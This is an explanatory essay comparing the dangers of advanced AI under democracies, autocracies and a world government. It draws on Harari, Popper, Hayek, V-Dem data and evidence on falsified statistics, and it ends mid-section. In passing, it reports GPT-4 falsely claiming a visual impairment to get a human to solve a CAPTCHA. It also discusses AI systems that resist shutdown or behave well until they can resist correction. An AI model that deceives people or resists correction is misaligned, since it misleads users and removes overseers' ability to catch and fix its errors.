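# Would a world government or a totalitarian regime control advanced AI more dangerously than democracies?

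## What is being compared, and what counts as danger

Advanced AI means AI systems at least as capable as today's best, including possible future systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. People who study its risks disagree about which kind of government could control it most safely. Some fear dictatorships most, because few people inside one can contradict the ruler. Others fear a world of competing states, where nobody has the authority to make every developer slow down. A world government, a single authority with enforceable power over all states, could end that competition, but no foreign country would be left to step in if that government went wrong.

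The disagreement already matters for policy. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to pace the development of the most capable models. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his condition that American companies not slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would then pull ahead. That condition makes sense only if the same AI is more dangerous in the Party's hands than in American ones. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

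Suppose a dictatorship, a democracy and a world government are each about to hand control of their electricity grid to the same AI system. The system has a flaw its makers have missed. Under rare conditions, it reports that the load is safe when it is dangerous. In each case, who could notice the flaw, and who could stop the deployment?

In the dictatorship, an engineer might notice the problem but would have to report it to a superior who has already promised the ruler a success, and only the ruler could call the project off. Neighbouring countries would at least see the blackouts and could keep the system off their own grids. In the democracy, the engineer could also go to a journalist, an opposition legislator or a judge. Several bodies could order a halt, though they might take months, and they could also delay a repair. Under a world government, the engineer would have these outside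 options only if that government were democratic. Either way, no independent neighbour would be running a different grid for comparison.

Noticing a problem and stopping it are both parts of what *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls a control loop. Whoever is in control senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes, and repeats this until the goal is reached or changed. Control can fail at any of these steps. The power to shut down a project within the hour is useless to a ruler who never hears about its flaws. Even if a free press reports a flaw, this achieves little when no official can act on it.

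### The regimes

In this comparison, a democracy is a state where voters can remove their rulers in competitive elections, and where courts, a legislature and a free press limit those rulers in the meantime. An authoritarian regime is a state where voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections, though it may leave much else alone, including private firms, universities and churches. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to control all organised social life and enforces an official ideology. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a study by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the difference as the "complete, enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". For the grid, the difference is how many people outside the government could still examine the AI system and talk to one another about it.

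The standard count of regimes comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, its term for authoritarian regimes, at the end of 2025. Of the democracies, 31 are liberal, meaning that courts and the legislature constrain the executive and the law protects civil liberties. The other 56 are electoral democracies, which hold free and fair multiparty elections but do not meet that standard. Of the autocracies, 57 are electoral, meaning that they hold multiparty elections but without enough fairness or freedom of expression and association to count as democracies. The other 35 are closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. About 74 per cent of the world's people live in autocracies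 and only 7 per cent in liberal democracies.

These figures are uncertain because 21 countries lie so close to the dividing line that measurement error could put them on the other side. Nord and colleagues therefore give a range of 74 to 95 democracies. They have no separate category for totalitarian regimes, so their count doesn't show how many of those exist.

The United States matters most here because its companies build the most capable AI. Nord and colleagues moved it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, the first time in over 50 years that it has not counted as liberal, though they mark it as a borderline case. China is a closed autocracy. Nord and colleagues' ratings of American elections held steady, but their measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third within the year, to its lowest point in over a century. The definition of democracy above requires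 working courts, a legislature and a free press as well as elections, so the United States fits it less well than it did a few years ago. Anyone who treats democracies as a fixed group with fixed safeguards will misjudge the United States.

A world government could be as democratic as Denmark or as totalitarian as North Korea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader term, "singleton", that covers both. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows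 and enforces on everyone else. Bostrom also allows for a singleton whose inhabitants pursue quite different aims and decide its policy through elected representatives.

A world government is one type of singleton, but not every world government would qualify. Bostrom excludes one that has independent space colonies within reach, and by the same test, one that its own generals could overthrow would also fail. In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

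### Three scales

Broadly, power becomes more concentrated when fewer people need to agree or cooperate before a decision can bind everyone. This can happen when states merge, when a ruler ignores the courts, or when one company pulls far ahead in AI, and none of these changes implies the others. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "concentrated power" as one quantity, so it helps to separate three scales: the number of independent governments, the accountability of each government to the people it rules, and the concentration of AI capability, meaning how few people or organizations control the most capable systems.

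| Arrangement | Independent governments | Accountability | Who holds the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic world government | One | High | Undetermined: one public agency, or many firms under one law |
| Totalitarian world government | One | Close to none | Most likely the leader or party |
| World of rival states (today) | Many | Mixed | A few firms, mostly in one country |
| Single national dictatorship | One among many | Low | Depends on whether it leads or trails its rivals |

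A democratic world government and a totalitarian one would each be the only government, but they would differ in almost everything else. The argument that a world government would be dangerous because nobody could vote it out is about accountability, so it doesn't apply to the democratic version. Both versions would be dangerous if the problem is that no rival could overtake a world government or offer its people refuge. A national dictatorship is as unaccountable as a totalitarian world government, but it has neighbours, and how much harm it can do with AI depends heavily on how its systems compare with theirs.

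The most capable AI currently comes from the United States, with China second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. The leading public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article also cited an estimate that the gap might widen to nine months. Other countries produce far fewer models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

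ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow closely on American work. The gap therefore depends partly on how much American companies let others see, and a gap of months is small next to the lifetime of a government. Computing power is much less evenly spread than AI models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China.

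Concentration by country also differs from concentration by firm. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States against a rotating cast of dozens of strong developers in China. On that count the closed autocracy has more serious developers than the electoral democracy, which is the reverse of what one would expect if political and technical concentration went together. (How far a Chinese developer could defy the Party is a question about accountability, and a long list of companies does not answer it.)

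The dispersed end of each scale can be dangerous too. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks could push a society out on either side. It could give officials the means to watch and control everybody, which they call a "despotic Leviathan". It could also spread so quickly to companies and private groups that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern them, which they call an "absent Leviathan". A country with an absent Leviathan might have free elections and an excellent press but no one able to switch off the faulty grid.

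### Three kinds of danger

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct the systems. The faulty grid system may be a mild case. In the extreme case, a highly capable system resists every attempt to shut it down.

Deliberate misuse by rulers differs from loss of control because the AI does what the rulers want, and the harm comes from their aims, such as tracking dissidents or attacking a neighbour. Chin and colleagues would distinguish the two less sharply, with some reason. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that control is always relative to somebody. Under a working system of mass surveillance, the ruler is in control and the population has lost it. The distinction is still useful for comparing governments because a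 remedy for one danger can make the other worse. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would end loss of control for that owner, but it would also remove one of the few obstacles in a tyrant's way.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is extremely hard to reverse, even over centuries. 80,000 Hours worries about "stable totalitarianism", in which a totalitarian regime lasts for many centuries or forever. Past totalitarian regimes fell to foreign enemies, domestic resistance or succession problems. AI might weaken all three threats through military superiority, surveillance, and systems that keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler dies. Lock-in does not require a world government. 80,000 Hours also considers a regime that entrenches itself in one large country while the rest of the world carries on, which would still condemn a substantial part of humanity to live under it.

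To say that one form of government is more dangerous than another, we need to know the probability of each danger under it, its severity, and how hard it would be to undo. Reversibility is easy to neglect, but it can decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that one form of government brings a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that lasts ten years, and another brings a 1 per cent chance of an equally severe disaster that lasts a thousand. The expected loss is one year of disaster under the first and ten years under the second, so the second is ten times worse, even though its record over an ordinary lifetime would be better.

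Estimates of the risk are little better than guesses. 80,000 Hours put the chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible at 25 per cent, the chance that some leader or group will then attempt it at 25 per cent, and the chance that the attempt will succeed at 5 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about 0.3 per cent over roughly the next century, though they say they are very unsure of every number. The 5 per cent is low partly because they expect the rest of the world to resist, so that figure doesn't carry over to a world government, which would have no other states to oppose it.

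A government can also do well on one danger and badly on another. A world dictatorship could ban every risky experiment, lowering the chance that a reckless company loses control of its system, while exposing its subjects to a greater risk of misuse and a far greater risk of lock-in. The opposite might be true of a world of competing democracies. Which seems more dangerous depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is in the first place, and on whether anyone would be left to correct the mistake afterwards.

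These different weightings lead to two rival theses. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has championed the first, that advanced AI is most dangerous when controlled by a ruler or party that admits no error, because nobody under such a regime can find and reverse a mistake in time. The second is that advanced AI is most dangerous where no central authority exists, because rivalry will drive some state or company to build a system that nobody can control. This thesis starts from the arms races that Bostrom thinks a singleton could end.

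## The argument from claimed infallibility

Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), a history of how societies gathered and used information, treats political systems as networks. A totalitarian state tries to bring all information to one hub, where the ruler makes the decisions. In a democracy, information also travels along many channels that never pass through the government. Harari calls institutions such as independent courts and peer-reviewed journals self-correcting mechanisms, because they can find and help reverse the errors of those in charge.

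In his view, large groups need both order and truth, and they usually put order first. Building an atom bomb takes physicists who get the facts right, but it also takes miners, builders and farmers, and a story unites those people more easily than an equation. The physicists therefore tend to take orders from specialists in ideology. An institution that keeps announcing awkward facts looks like a threat to order, so a ruler always has a reason to silence it.

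In an interview with the magazine *Noema*, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari applies this to AI. Soviet planners made bad decisions partly because nobody at the centre could absorb so much information, and an AI might absorb it. Harari replies that the AI would still be fallible. A "Leninist AI", as he calls it, would sooner or later make terrible mistakes, and no mechanism would exist to correct them. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

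1. Advanced AI will make serious errors.
2. Correcting those errors takes institutions that are free to say the centre is wrong.
3. Regimes that claim to be infallible suppress such institutions.
4. These regimes may extend the same faith to their AI.

Therefore their AI errors will persist and grow.

A claim to infallibility here means an official position that the leader, the party or the doctrine cannot be fundamentally wrong. Premises 1 to 3 would be enough to make errors last longer. Premise 4 makes them last longer still, because a ruler who trusts the system has no reason to order even a private check. The errors would grow only if the regime kept giving the system more to control, which it probably would if it believed the system was working well. None of the premises is about democracies, so the conclusion that democracies are safer requires a further premise that their institutions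 catch AI errors in time.

The core idea is much older than AI. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper thought that political philosophers since Plato had asked the wrong question when they asked who should rule. Because any ruler may be wicked or incompetent, he asked instead how institutions could stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. He divided governments into those that people can remove without bloodshed, for instance by voting, and those that they can remove only by revolution. He didn't claim that voters choose well, but he preferred a bad policy in a democracy, where people could work peacefully to change it, to the rule of a wise tyrant.

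The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), extends this from rulers to knowledge in general. He argues that what people know is always incomplete, so mistakes are inevitable, and a society's prospects depend on whether it keeps the means of finding and fixing them. He likewise judges voting systems by how easily they let voters get rid of a government and its policies. In an imagined dialogue, he has Socrates wonder whether all of morality might follow from a single rule against destroying the means of correcting mistakes.

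### Harari's earlier view

Harari (2018), in his *Atlantic* essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, had argued almost the reverse. He already saw democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data, and thought dictatorships lost in the twentieth century because concentrating information was inefficient. AI could change that, since machine learning works better with more data. A government that made all its citizens have their DNA sequenced and share their medical records would gain an immense advantage in medical research over countries that kept such data private. The old handicap of authoritarian regimes might become their "decisive advantage". He also thought that AI would "probably always obey its human masters", and that this was the reason to fear it.

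By 2024 Harari no longer assumed that AI would obey. He now calls it an agent because it can make decisions that its makers neither chose nor expected. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he names the violence in Myanmar in 2016–17 as a turning point. Facebook had given its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site longer, and hateful conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority were effective at this. According to Harari, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the algorithm, rather than the user, had started 53 per cent of the videos watched in Myanmar, and 70 per cent of the views of one hateful video. These events came before the *Atlantic* essay, so he must have given them more weight afterwards.

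He still makes the point about efficiency in the Spotmedia interview, where he says that replacing Soviet-style officials with AI might make centralised networks superior. The two positions are compatible, because an AI can process more information than any ministry and still pursue the wrong goal. More data helps with questions that the data can settle, as when researchers check a genetic prediction against patients. But if officials chose a bad target and the system counts every hit as a success, more data only helps it hit that target more often. A centralised regime with good AI might therefore outperform democracies for years, then do much worse once something went seriously wrong.

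### Which errors need free institutions?

The easiest premise to accept is that AI will make serious errors, but some errors are harder to find than others. Harari recounts that in October 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian labourer's "Good morning" into "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him when they realised the mistake, which any reader of Arabic could have pointed out. The error of the algorithm in Myanmar was harder to find because the algorithm was succeeding by Facebook's own measure.

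Deception is even harder to catch, because overseers who rely on a system's own account of itself will miss it. In a review titled *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Robinson describes a test in which OpenAI asked its model GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 asked a human worker on an online marketplace for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a visual impairment.

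Harari goes too far when he says that anything whose behaviour we could fully anticipate would not be AI, and that people who hope to build in safety mechanisms have misunderstood the problem. Partial prediction is often enough. AlphaZero, a chess program he discusses in the 2018 essay, played moves that looked strange to human experts, but its makers could be sure that it would play only legal ones. Premise 1 requires only that some serious errors will get past the people who build and test these systems.

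Premise 2 holds for some errors but not others. A bomb based on false physics doesn't explode, so a regime can discover the error without a free press. The Soviet Union tested a working atom bomb in 1949, but Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity dominated its biology into the 1960s. Bad harvests have many possible causes, so officials could always blame something other than his theory. A closed regime could probably correct an AI system that blacked out the capital. Correcting one that wrongly identified people as dissidents would be much harder, because the victims would be the first to know and nobody would have to listen to them.

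Free institutions also have to understand the systems they scrutinize. In November 2026 *The Humanist Review of AI* published a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division. As the Romanian news site Ziare reports in *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*, Harari fears that within five, ten or twenty years AI could develop systems of finance, government and science that humanity cannot understand. He compares people to cows, whose lives depend on bond markets they don't know exist. Deccan Herald's review of the book, *Will AI shape our political future*, applies the worry to democracies, where voters who don't understand the AI behind a decision can hardly challenge the leaders who rely on it.

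If Harari is right about the cows, democracies lose much of the advantage his own argument gives them. They keep some of it because a reporter who doesn't know how the software works can still show that innocent people are losing their homes. But the reporter needs a source of information other than the AI. Robinson warns that if AI replaces every other source, errors will go uncorrected because "AI doesn't know what it doesn't know".

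### Regimes that reverse course

Premise 3 looks safe, because an enforced claim to infallibility rules out independent critics almost by definition. But many authoritarian regimes make no such claim, or make it only in part. Most autocracies hold multiparty elections of some kind, and many autocrats justify their rule by growth or public order rather than by doctrine. Even regimes with an official doctrine have reversed course. Lenin replaced grain seizures with a tax and allowed private trade in 1921, Vietnam's Communist Party turned to market reforms in 1986, and China dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks at the end of 2022.

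This is a good objection to the idea that such regimes never correct anything, but a weaker one to the claim that they correct mistakes late and only when it suits their leaders. Lenin changed policy after peasant revolts and a naval mutiny, and China turned to markets only after Mao died. A regime can evidently admit that a policy failed without first letting outsiders say so. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party formally blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution, but it insisted that his achievements outweighed his mistakes and did not allow its own right to rule to be questioned.

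Pragmatic autocrats would probably fix an AI system that lost money or failed in battle. They have much less reason to fix one that jails innocent people, since those errors don't threaten anyone in power and admitting them would cast doubt on every earlier conviction.

Democracies can also face claims of infallibility. In Harari's account, populist movements present a charismatic leader as the infallible voice of the people and teach supporters to distrust the institutions that might contradict him. Harari also stresses that elections alone are not enough. In Russia and Venezuela, voters gave power to leaders who then refused to give it up. A ruler who controls the courts and the media can keep holding elections and win them every time. Premise 3 depends on whether critics can still speak and act, and they can gradually lose that ability while the country still holds elections.

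Premise 4 is the most speculative. Harari compares claims that AI is infallible with the history of the Bible, whose texts church officials selected and edited before believers came to regard them as infallible. Presumably the parallel is that people could forget how many fallible choices went into an AI system. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a commercial study guide, quotes Harari's description of dictators as probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" and says that dictators increasingly trust AI systems.

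There are reasons to expect the opposite. A party that claims the final word on truth would create a rival by letting a machine overrule it, and Harari himself says that autocrats should fear an AI that could manipulate them. Such a party might censor its AI instead, but the system would then repeat official doctrine back to the officials who rely on it.

People other than dictators also trust machines too much. The 2018 essay describes ordinary people relying on Google's search results instead of their own judgement. In the *Noema* interview, Harari reports a dispute over how Israel's army used AI to choose targets in Gaza. Some people told him that soldiers bombed what the AI selected with very little human review, while others said that analysts checked each target thoroughly. He was not sure whom to believe. Premise 4 would count against dictatorships in particular only if they trusted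 AI more than other governments do, and Harari's examples don't show that.

### Slow correction in democracies

Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, a post on a personal blog, agrees that self-correcting institutions are better than others but argues that Harari overestimates how fast and how well they work. Plenty of history supports this criticism. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts were warning against it by 1925. Regulators started to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The United States had competitive elections, a free press and independent scientists throughout, but a profitable industry defended the product, and the harm was slow and hard to trace.

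Harari's leading example has the same problem. He says that social media algorithms have already fragmented American society and endangered its democracy. The companies behind them are mostly American, so they answer to the courts, journalists and voters that his argument relies on. Either those institutions failed to correct a serious AI error for many years, or the error was less serious than he says. He also explains why voters may not help. The truth is often complicated and painful, and he thinks a politician who told Israelis the whole truth about their conflict with the Palestinians would be certain to lose.

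Elections are also slow compared with AI development. They come every few years, while leading developers release new models every few months, so a system that angers voters may be obsolete before the next election. This would be a decisive objection if elections were the only check, but a judge can suspend a programme within days and a newspaper can publish overnight. An autocrat may be faster than either, because he needs nobody's agreement to switch a system off. But in a democracy many more people can start a correction without asking permission, which matters most when the person in charge doesn't want one.

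Harari concedes that strong self-correcting mechanisms sometimes destabilise a society from within. He also describes the Catholic Church, whose mechanisms he considers weak, as perhaps the most successful institution in history by longevity, spread and power. Its success is a reason to doubt that regimes that deny their errors will collapse because of them. If such an institution can last for many centuries, a regime's AI errors might last as long, which brings the argument close to the danger of lock-in.

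### Errors that nobody can undo

So far, somebody has always been left to make the correction. If the first serious error is irreversible, a free press and an independent court may arrive too late to do anything. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

expected harm = p × (D + c × T)

Here p is the chance of a serious error, D is the immediate and permanent damage, c is the further damage each month, and T is the number of months until somebody corrects the error. Self-correcting institutions reduce T. Suppose p is 10 per cent and c is 1 under both a democracy and a dictatorship. The democracy corrects its error after 6 months and the dictatorship after 60. If there is no permanent damage, the expected harm is 0.6 in the democracy and 6 in the dictatorship, which makes the dictatorship ten times as dangerous.

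Now suppose that the error lets an AI system escape human control for good, and set D at 1,000. The expected harm becomes 100.6 in the democracy and 106 in the dictatorship, a difference of about 5 per cent. The expected harm now depends almost entirely on p, which fast correction does not reduce in this example. If the democracy could halve its chance of making the error, its expected harm would fall to 50.3.

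Harari's own view of AI strengthens the objection. Asked whether companies could just shut AI systems down, he says this would work only on a very small scale. Once AI systems help run armies, hospitals and schools all over the world, he says, people who discover a big mistake a few years later cannot shut all of these down. In that case T would be long under every government, and the argument would show that dictatorships are more dangerous only if democracies are also better at foreseeing errors.

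A world government or a totalitarian regime might control advanced AI more dangerously than democracies would. A government that has to defend its plans to opposition politicians and outside scientists is more likely to hear about a flaw while it can still change the plan. Popper recommended piecemeal reform for a related reason: if each step is small, people can see what went wrong and undo it. He thought that attempts to redesign a whole society needed strong rule by a few and were likely to end in dictatorship. But a cautious government of any type can follow his advice. China tried market reforms in a few coastal zones before extending them, while companies in democracies can release an AI product to millions of people at once.

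Quick correction can also improve foresight if small failures come before large ones. A country that investigates minor AI accidents in public may learn enough to avoid a major one, a lesson it will miss if it hides them. GPT-4's deceptive claim about its eyesight, for example, was harmless and gave researchers something to study. But a system that behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to resist correction would give no such warning, leaving an open society nearly as unprepared as a closed one.

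Deutsch would answer that nobody can foresee every problem, so a society should build up the knowledge and wealth to deal with whatever comes. That is sensible advice for most problems, but it doesn't help with an error that destroys the ability to respond. The rule he gives to Socrates is more useful here because it forbids governments from taking any step that would destroy that ability. There is little direct evidence on whether democracies obey that rule more often.

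### Do results vary more under autocrats?

Economic growth offers some indirect evidence. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991), the economist Raaj Sah argued that the performance of centralised societies should be more volatile, because it depends heavily on the ability of the few people who make the decisions. When many people decide, their individual errors partly cancel out.

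Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested how much a country's economic growth depends on its leader. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is usually misleading, because a failing economy can bring a leader down. They therefore studied 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents, as the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth shifted after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strong in autocracies, but there was no clear effect in democracies. Across the sample, they estimated that a change of one standard deviation in the quality of the leader (roughly the gap between an average leader and a fairly good one) alters annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Over twenty years, that would make a country about a third richer or a quarter poorer than it would otherwise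 have been.

Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance*, tested Sah's idea by comparing countries' growth rates. Growth rates differed more between less democratic countries, and they varied more over time within those countries. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of periods before and after a leader's death, because autocracies are often poor and dependent on a few exports, which makes growth uneven under any government.

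A wider spread of outcomes matters most when the worst outcome is permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracies and autocracies both average 3 on a score of how well they handle a dangerous technology, and that −5 or below is a disaster. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for democracies and 4 for autocracies, the chance of disaster is about 0.003 per cent for a democracy and 2.3 per cent for an autocracy. Doubling the spread makes disaster roughly 700 times as likely, even though the averages are equal. Real outcomes needn't follow a bell curve, but the example shows why a good average record isn't very reassuring when one failure could be permanent.

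Economic growth is very different from AI safety, and the wide spread among autocrats includes unusually good ones. A careful autocrat might restrain AI more firmly than any democracy would, at least until a successor changed the policy. The leaders' deaths that Jones and Olken studied ended good policies as well as bad ones, but they gave each country a chance to change course. Harari warns that computers could create "despots that never die". If an AI system kept enforcing a ruler's decisions after his death, that chance might disappear.

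## The argument from weak feedback

Harari's argument is about rulers who will not admit mistakes, but a ruler who is eager to hear about his mistakes may do little better. If he punishes people who displease him, they stop telling him what he doesn't want to hear, and he learns of failures late or never.

Suppose a dictator orders every hospital to let an AI system decide which patients need urgent treatment, and the system overlooks a common kind of stroke. Families notice the deaths but keep quiet, because the ruler has praised the system on television. Hospital directors leave the deaths out of their reports. The provincial health chief promotes the directors with the best figures, so the others learn to send him similar ones. The ruler sees excellent results from every hospital and extends the system to ambulances. This can happen even if nobody believes the AI is infallible and everyone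 except the ruler knows about the problem.

Small exaggerations compound. If five levels of officials each raise a figure by 10 per cent before passing it on, the figure that reaches the capital is 61 per cent too high.

A government can also lose information that it never asked anyone to suppress. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of the research, cites a study of Russia in which private media firms removed advertisements with anti-regime messages even though the state had not explicitly told them to. Performance targets distort the information that does reach the government. *Capturing Clicks*, a study of 213 Chinese city governments on the messaging app WeChat, found that superiors rank propaganda officials by views and likes, and that the officials use clickbait about as often as celebrities do. A superior who looked only at the rankings might conclude that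 the propaganda was popular with the public.

### Two problems with knowledge at the centre

Citizens contribute to this by misrepresenting what they want because they fear how others will react. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It misleads other citizens as well as the ruler. Imagine ten people, most of whom secretly oppose the government. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join once they see two protesters, the fourth needs to see three, and so on up to the ninth, who needs to see eight. The tenth will never protest. On an ordinary day, one person protests and nobody follows, so the ruler sees only one critic. But if the second person becomes slightly bolder and needs to see only one protester, the second joins, then the third, then the fourth, until nine people are protesting.

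Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a ruler punishes dissent, the less he can learn about what people think and what is going wrong, so his power gives him more reason to be afraid. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In December 1989, four days before his death, he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled for him in Bucharest. He evidently expected cheers, and his shock at the jeering is visible on film.

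Friedrich Hayek had identified a different problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on consists of small facts about particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which supplier has spare stock. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and no planner could collect and use it all before it went out of date. Prices partly solve this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

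Both problems leave the centre ignorant, so they are easy to confuse. If everybody began telling the truth, Wintrobe's problem would disappear, but Hayek's planner would still have too many reports to read. A very capable AI might read them all and so ease Hayek's problem, at least for facts that people can put into words or numbers. It would not help with Wintrobe's problem if the reports were false.

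Harari's 2018 essay thought AI could cure the old weakness of dictatorships because it treated that weakness mainly as Hayek's problem, the difficulty of gathering and processing dispersed information centrally. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, summarises their case that officials manipulate any figures that affect their careers, and that machine learning cannot solve this political problem. Machine learning may also add a new problem, because a policing system that sends more officers to one district will record more offences there, which seems to justify sending still more. Democracies have this trouble too, but they have more critics who can point it out. Farrell concedes that the essay's claims were plausible but unproven.

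### When ignorance is survivable

Gehlbach and colleagues asked whether the dilemma really makes repressive rulers less secure. In their model, a popular ruler always receives public displays of support. An unpopular ruler receives them with a probability, q, that rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. If p is the chance that he is popular before anyone has cheered, his chance of being popular after they cheer is:

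p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose p is 30 per cent. In a mild regime where q is 10 per cent, cheering raises the ruler's confidence that he is popular to 81 per cent. In a harsh regime where q is 90 per cent, cheering raises his confidence only to 32 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from it.

The harsh ruler may still be safe. His security forces are already on the payroll, so he can deploy them at little extra expense whatever the crowd does, and in the model this always prevents a successful revolt. A moderately repressive ruler is most at risk. Deploying troops is more expensive for him, so he sometimes holds them back in the hope that the cheers are sincere, and is sometimes overthrown as a result. He benefits from elections that he manipulates but real opponents can contest, because they reveal some discontent and his victories discourage challengers.

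The harsh ruler's solution works much less well for AI. He can use troops to put down a revolt he didn't foresee, but troops can't fix an AI flaw that his engineers are hiding from him. The nearest equivalent would be to shut down every system that might be unsafe, which would badly weaken a ruler who relies on AI for growth and weapons.

In an earlier paper of the same title, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) went further and argued that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment to produce exactly the self-censorship he wants. That would be hard to do, because he would have to punish people who criticise his rule while rewarding engineers who criticise his projects, and the engineers would have to trust him to tell the difference. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives a reason to expect repression to make the dilemma worse. In its model, repression raises the stakes of losing power,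 so the dictator chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely and then leads to more repression.

### Grain and growth figures

The Great Leap Forward is the worst case. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged China's farms into huge communes and promised enormous harvests. Local officials competed to report such harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain. Later official figures put the harvest at about 200 million. It fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959, yet the state took roughly 40 per cent of it, up from about 25 per cent two years earlier, and kept exporting grain. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 16 million to 45 million.

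Career incentives measurably affected how much grain provincial leaders took. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who stood to gain more from promotion. The alternates took about 3 per cent more grain in excess of normal levels, which Kung and Chen link to a higher death rate.

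Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* that the countryside as a whole kept enough food to avoid a severe famine, and that more people died in places that produced more grain per head. They trace much of this to procurement quotas that the government based on expected harvests and could not adjust when the harvest failed. This is partly Hayek's problem, since even a government with honest officials would have struggled to reset thousands of quotas in time. Fear made it worse, because a local official who asked for a lower quota could look disloyal.

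Mao did hear some bad news. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against officials with similar doubts, after which few people were willing to repeat the warning. Technology can sometimes get around falsified reports. Modern satellites and AI could have estimated the harvest without asking any official, but they would not have made Mao act on the estimate.

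More recent evidence comes from growth statistics. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures from 184 countries with the brightness of their lights at night, which satellites record and governments cannot easily fake. For the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. The gap was wider where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker checks. He concluded that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent. With a 35 per cent overstatement, a country that grew by 4 per cent a year would report 5.4 per cent, and after ten years it would claim to be 69 per cent richer when it was 48 per cent richer.

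These results show that the published figures are wrong, but not that rulers believe them. A government may give foreign investors false figures while keeping accurate ones for itself. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, said in 2007 that his province's growth figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Clever rulers can find substitutes like these, but only if they first suspect that the official figures are wrong.

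### Training AI on frightened people

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether the dictator's dilemma also affects machine learning. Censors use AI to detect politically dangerous posts, and the AI learns from what people have written. If people have learned to avoid dangerous subjects, the AI has few examples to learn from. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

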